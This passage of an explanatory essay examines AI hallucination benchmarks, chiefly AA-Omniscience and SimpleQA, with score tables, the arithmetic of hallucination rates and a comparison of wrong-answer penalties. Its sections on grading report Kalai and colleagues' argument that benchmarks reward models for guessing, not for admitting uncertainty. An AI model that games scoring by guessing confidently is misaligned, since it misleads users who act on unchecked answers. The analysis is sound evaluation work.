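By September 2026 the best scores were much higher. In a copy of that month's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an index of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grading model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna. In October, it released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. It also renamed the index the "net score".

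Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, then Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The figures missing for two of these models are calculated and marked "about" in the table.

| Model and version of the test | Accuracy | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, original | 67% | about 24% | about 9% | about 73% | 43 |
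| Claude Fable 5.1, version 1.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, version 1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

These calculations use rounded figures, so Claude Fable 5.1's rate on the original questions could be between 69% and 77%. That is not far below GPT-5's 81% in 2025, but Claude Fable 5.1 gave only half as many wrong answers because it answered many more questions correctly.

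Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Most models scored lower on version 1.1 because the easy questions were gone, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher. Small gaps between scores on the same version also mean little, because with 3,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives an index like Claude Fable 5.1's a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.1 but scored higher because it abstained far more often. It led on the net score, which also counts correct answers, but another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a lower hallucination rate, at 4%. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nonetheless describes Gemini 4 Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate.

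### How a small model gets a hallucination rate of 1%

MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in the September table, at 1%. For every 100 questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave only one wrong answer. It must have abstained on nearly all the rest, apart from any partly correct answers.

Suppose such a model answers 40 of 1,000 questions, 30 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on the other 960. Its hallucination rate is 10/970, or 1%, and its index is 2. Its caution would be impressive, since three quarters of its answers are right. But a model that picked 10 questions at random, got them all wrong and abstained on the other 990 would also have a rate of 1%. A low rate shows that a model rarely answers wrongly, but not that it can tell which answers it knows.

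Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the index. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in 2025. No model came close to this at the time, as even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions.

### Whether size predicts accuracy or abstention

Artificial Analysis plots its three figures against total parameter count for open-weight models, since developers of closed models rarely disclose their size. In the 2025 results, Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, had a higher index than the larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Two of Nvidia's Nemotron models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, scored higher than models of similar or greater size.

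Size therefore predicts accuracy much better than it predicts abstention. A larger model can still give fewer wrong answers at the same hallucination rate. If that rate is 60%, raising accuracy from 20% to 60% cuts wrong answers from 48% to 24% of all questions.

As with Zhou and colleagues' measure, the hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 680 of 1,000 questions correctly and 220 wrongly, and abstains on 100. Its rate is 220/320, or 69%. If it then learns the answers to 50 of the questions it had abstained on, it still gives 220 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 220/270, or 81%. A flat or rising rate in larger models therefore does not by itself show that they guess more.

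Post-training probably strongly influences abstention. *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* (The Decoder) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than the earlier Gemini 3's. Such a large change between two closely related versions is hard to explain by size alone. However, Google doesn't publish the models' sizes, and the versions may have differed in other ways.

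None of these plots isolates the effect of the amount of training text, because the models also differ in size and post-training.

General ability is an even less reliable guide to abstention. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the company's combined measure of intelligence in 2025 but had high hallucination rates. gpt-oss-120b also did badly in Smith and colleagues' test of academic references.

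### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Under ordinary grading, even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining, as the first section explained. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps hallucination persist after post-training. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that says when it is unsure and never hallucinates, and another that always guesses. The second scores higher on most benchmarks, so a developer who wants to lead the rankings has a reason to prefer it.

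They doubt that special tests for hallucination can solve the problem, because the many ordinary benchmarks would still reward guessing. Instead, they propose changing the ordinary benchmarks. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a stated threshold. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost

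t/(1 − t)

points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*.

With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but by their formula a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) Suppose a model is 60% likely to be right that the invented engineer Edda Quenby was born in Hull. Answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. If it were 90% likely to be right, answering would score 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6 on average, so it should answer. Under ordinary grading it should answer in both cases.

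Some school and university entrance exams have worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT and India's engineering entrance exam. Students knew the penalty in advance and could decide when to guess. Kalai and colleagues want models to be told the penalty too. Otherwise, a developer has to guess how much caution a test rewards, and no single model can be best at every level of caution unless it is always right. If a test states several thresholds, a tester can also check whether a model abstains more as the threshold rises.

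AA-Omniscience subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, which makes it worth answering only when a model is more than 50% sure, but the instructions given to the models don't include this threshold. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure is following the instructions sensibly, yet it loses points compared with one that answers at lower confidence.

### How the penalty changes the ranking

The choice of penalty matters a great deal. The table rescores four models from November 2025 with different penalties for a wrong answer.

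| Model | No penalty | Half a point | 1 point | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 5 | −6 | −50 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 21 | 5 | −56 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 32 | 12 | −71 |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5 scores higher than Claude 4.1 Opus, but a penalty of half a point is enough to reverse their order. With a penalty of 3 points, Claude 4.5 Haiku scores highest of the four real models despite giving the fewest correct answers, and none of them scores higher than it would have by abstaining on every question. This comparison is a little unfair, because the models might have abstained more often if the instructions had mentioned such a penalty.

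Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract only half a point for each wrong answer. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon would then be almost level, at about 57 and 56. With a 3-point penalty, Gemini 4 Carbon would lead by about 45 to 2. Someone who looks up every answer anyway may prefer Claude Fable 5.1, which gives about nine more correct answers per 100 questions, but Gemini 4 Carbon would probably suit people who act on answers without checking them.

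### Objections and uptake

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because grading rewards it, but they don't test this by training models under different scoring rules. Grading can be only part of the explanation, because the large developers all compete on much the same benchmarks, yet their models' hallucination rates ranged from 26% to 88% in November 2025. Post-training on human ratings may also encourage guessing.

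A more practical objection is that no single penalty suits every use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong release date for a film. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty would ideally reflect the real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They prefer an arbitrary threshold stated in the instructions. They also concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. A model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question, and one wrong answer may be much further from the truth than another.

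AA-Omniscience is limited by its questions, which are all in English and often come from American and British sources. GPT-5 wrote them, so their wording may favour GPT-5 and related models. The test also excludes search, which many chatbots now use. Jackson and colleagues reply that a model needs some knowledge to search well. For example, a model that doesn't know that "MCP" stands for Model Context Protocol may search for something else. Kalai and colleagues add that ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to find the answer.

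Tests that penalise errors have had some uptake. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis dropped three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, and added AA-Omniscience in version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted combined score. In version 5.0.1, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the combined score, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%.

Under this formula, a model's score can fall when it learns more, even if it makes no new mistakes. In the earlier example, a model learned the answers to 50 questions on which it had previously abstained. Its accuracy rose by 5 points, which adds 0.5 to the combined score, but its hallucination rate rose by nearly 13 points, which subtracts about 0.6. The combined score would therefore fall slightly.

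Harvey LAB-AA, the company's version of a legal benchmark, instead gives no credit to a document that contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This discourages models from padding good work with invented details, but it doesn't encourage them to abstain, because submitting nothing also gets no credit.

### SimpleQA and developers' own figures

AA-Omniscience built on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Human annotators wrote them, and each had to defeat at least one model in preliminary tests. SimpleQA also separated wrong answers from abstentions. Its main combined measure was an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares, right answers among all questions and right answers among those attempted. If *m* is the number of questions attempted, this works out to

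F = 2c/(N + m)

Another attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*p* to the numerator, so it raises the score whenever *p* is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 40% gains by answering any question it has more than a 20% chance of getting right. The F-score therefore discourages only guesses with a low chance of being right, and the threshold is lower for weaker models.

SimpleQA was meant for models without internet access, but the start-up Oumi later used it to test Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above Google's search results. According to The Decoder, Oumi ran 4,326 searches on behalf of the New York Times in October and again in February, after Google had upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers, up from 37%.

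Together, these figures imply that the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from about 54% to 40%. The newer system made fewer errors, but a user had less chance of confirming a right answer by opening the links. Oumi got both results by using another AI model to check the answers, and that model can make mistakes. A Google spokesperson called the study flawed, arguing that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for.

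Developers also publish factuality figures for their own models. Tom's Hardware reports Google's claim that Gemini 4 Carbon reduced unsupported claims by twice as much as Gemini 4 Argon did. This self-reported figure is relative, so it doesn't show how common such claims were before or how many remain.

### What the score leaves out

The undetected error rate cannot exceed the error rate, so AA-Omniscience sets an upper limit on undetected errors for its own questions. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 5% of them wrong and Claude Fable 5.1 about 22%. Readers would have to catch about four fifths of Claude Fable 5.1's errors to miss as few as Gemini 4 Carbon made in total. The readers in the earlier experiments caught a much smaller share.

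When two models have similar error rates, the test cannot show which one's errors are easier to notice. Its graders compare each reply with a reference answer that a user would not have. The models also give only the answer, without the explanations that, in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, made readers more trusting.

In one of the grading examples, the question is which Arkansas county contained a farm at the centre of a 1963 court case. The correct answer is Faulkner County, but the model answered Polk County, which is also in Arkansas. Few readers would suspect the error, but the benchmark deducts one point for it, the same as for naming a county in another state.
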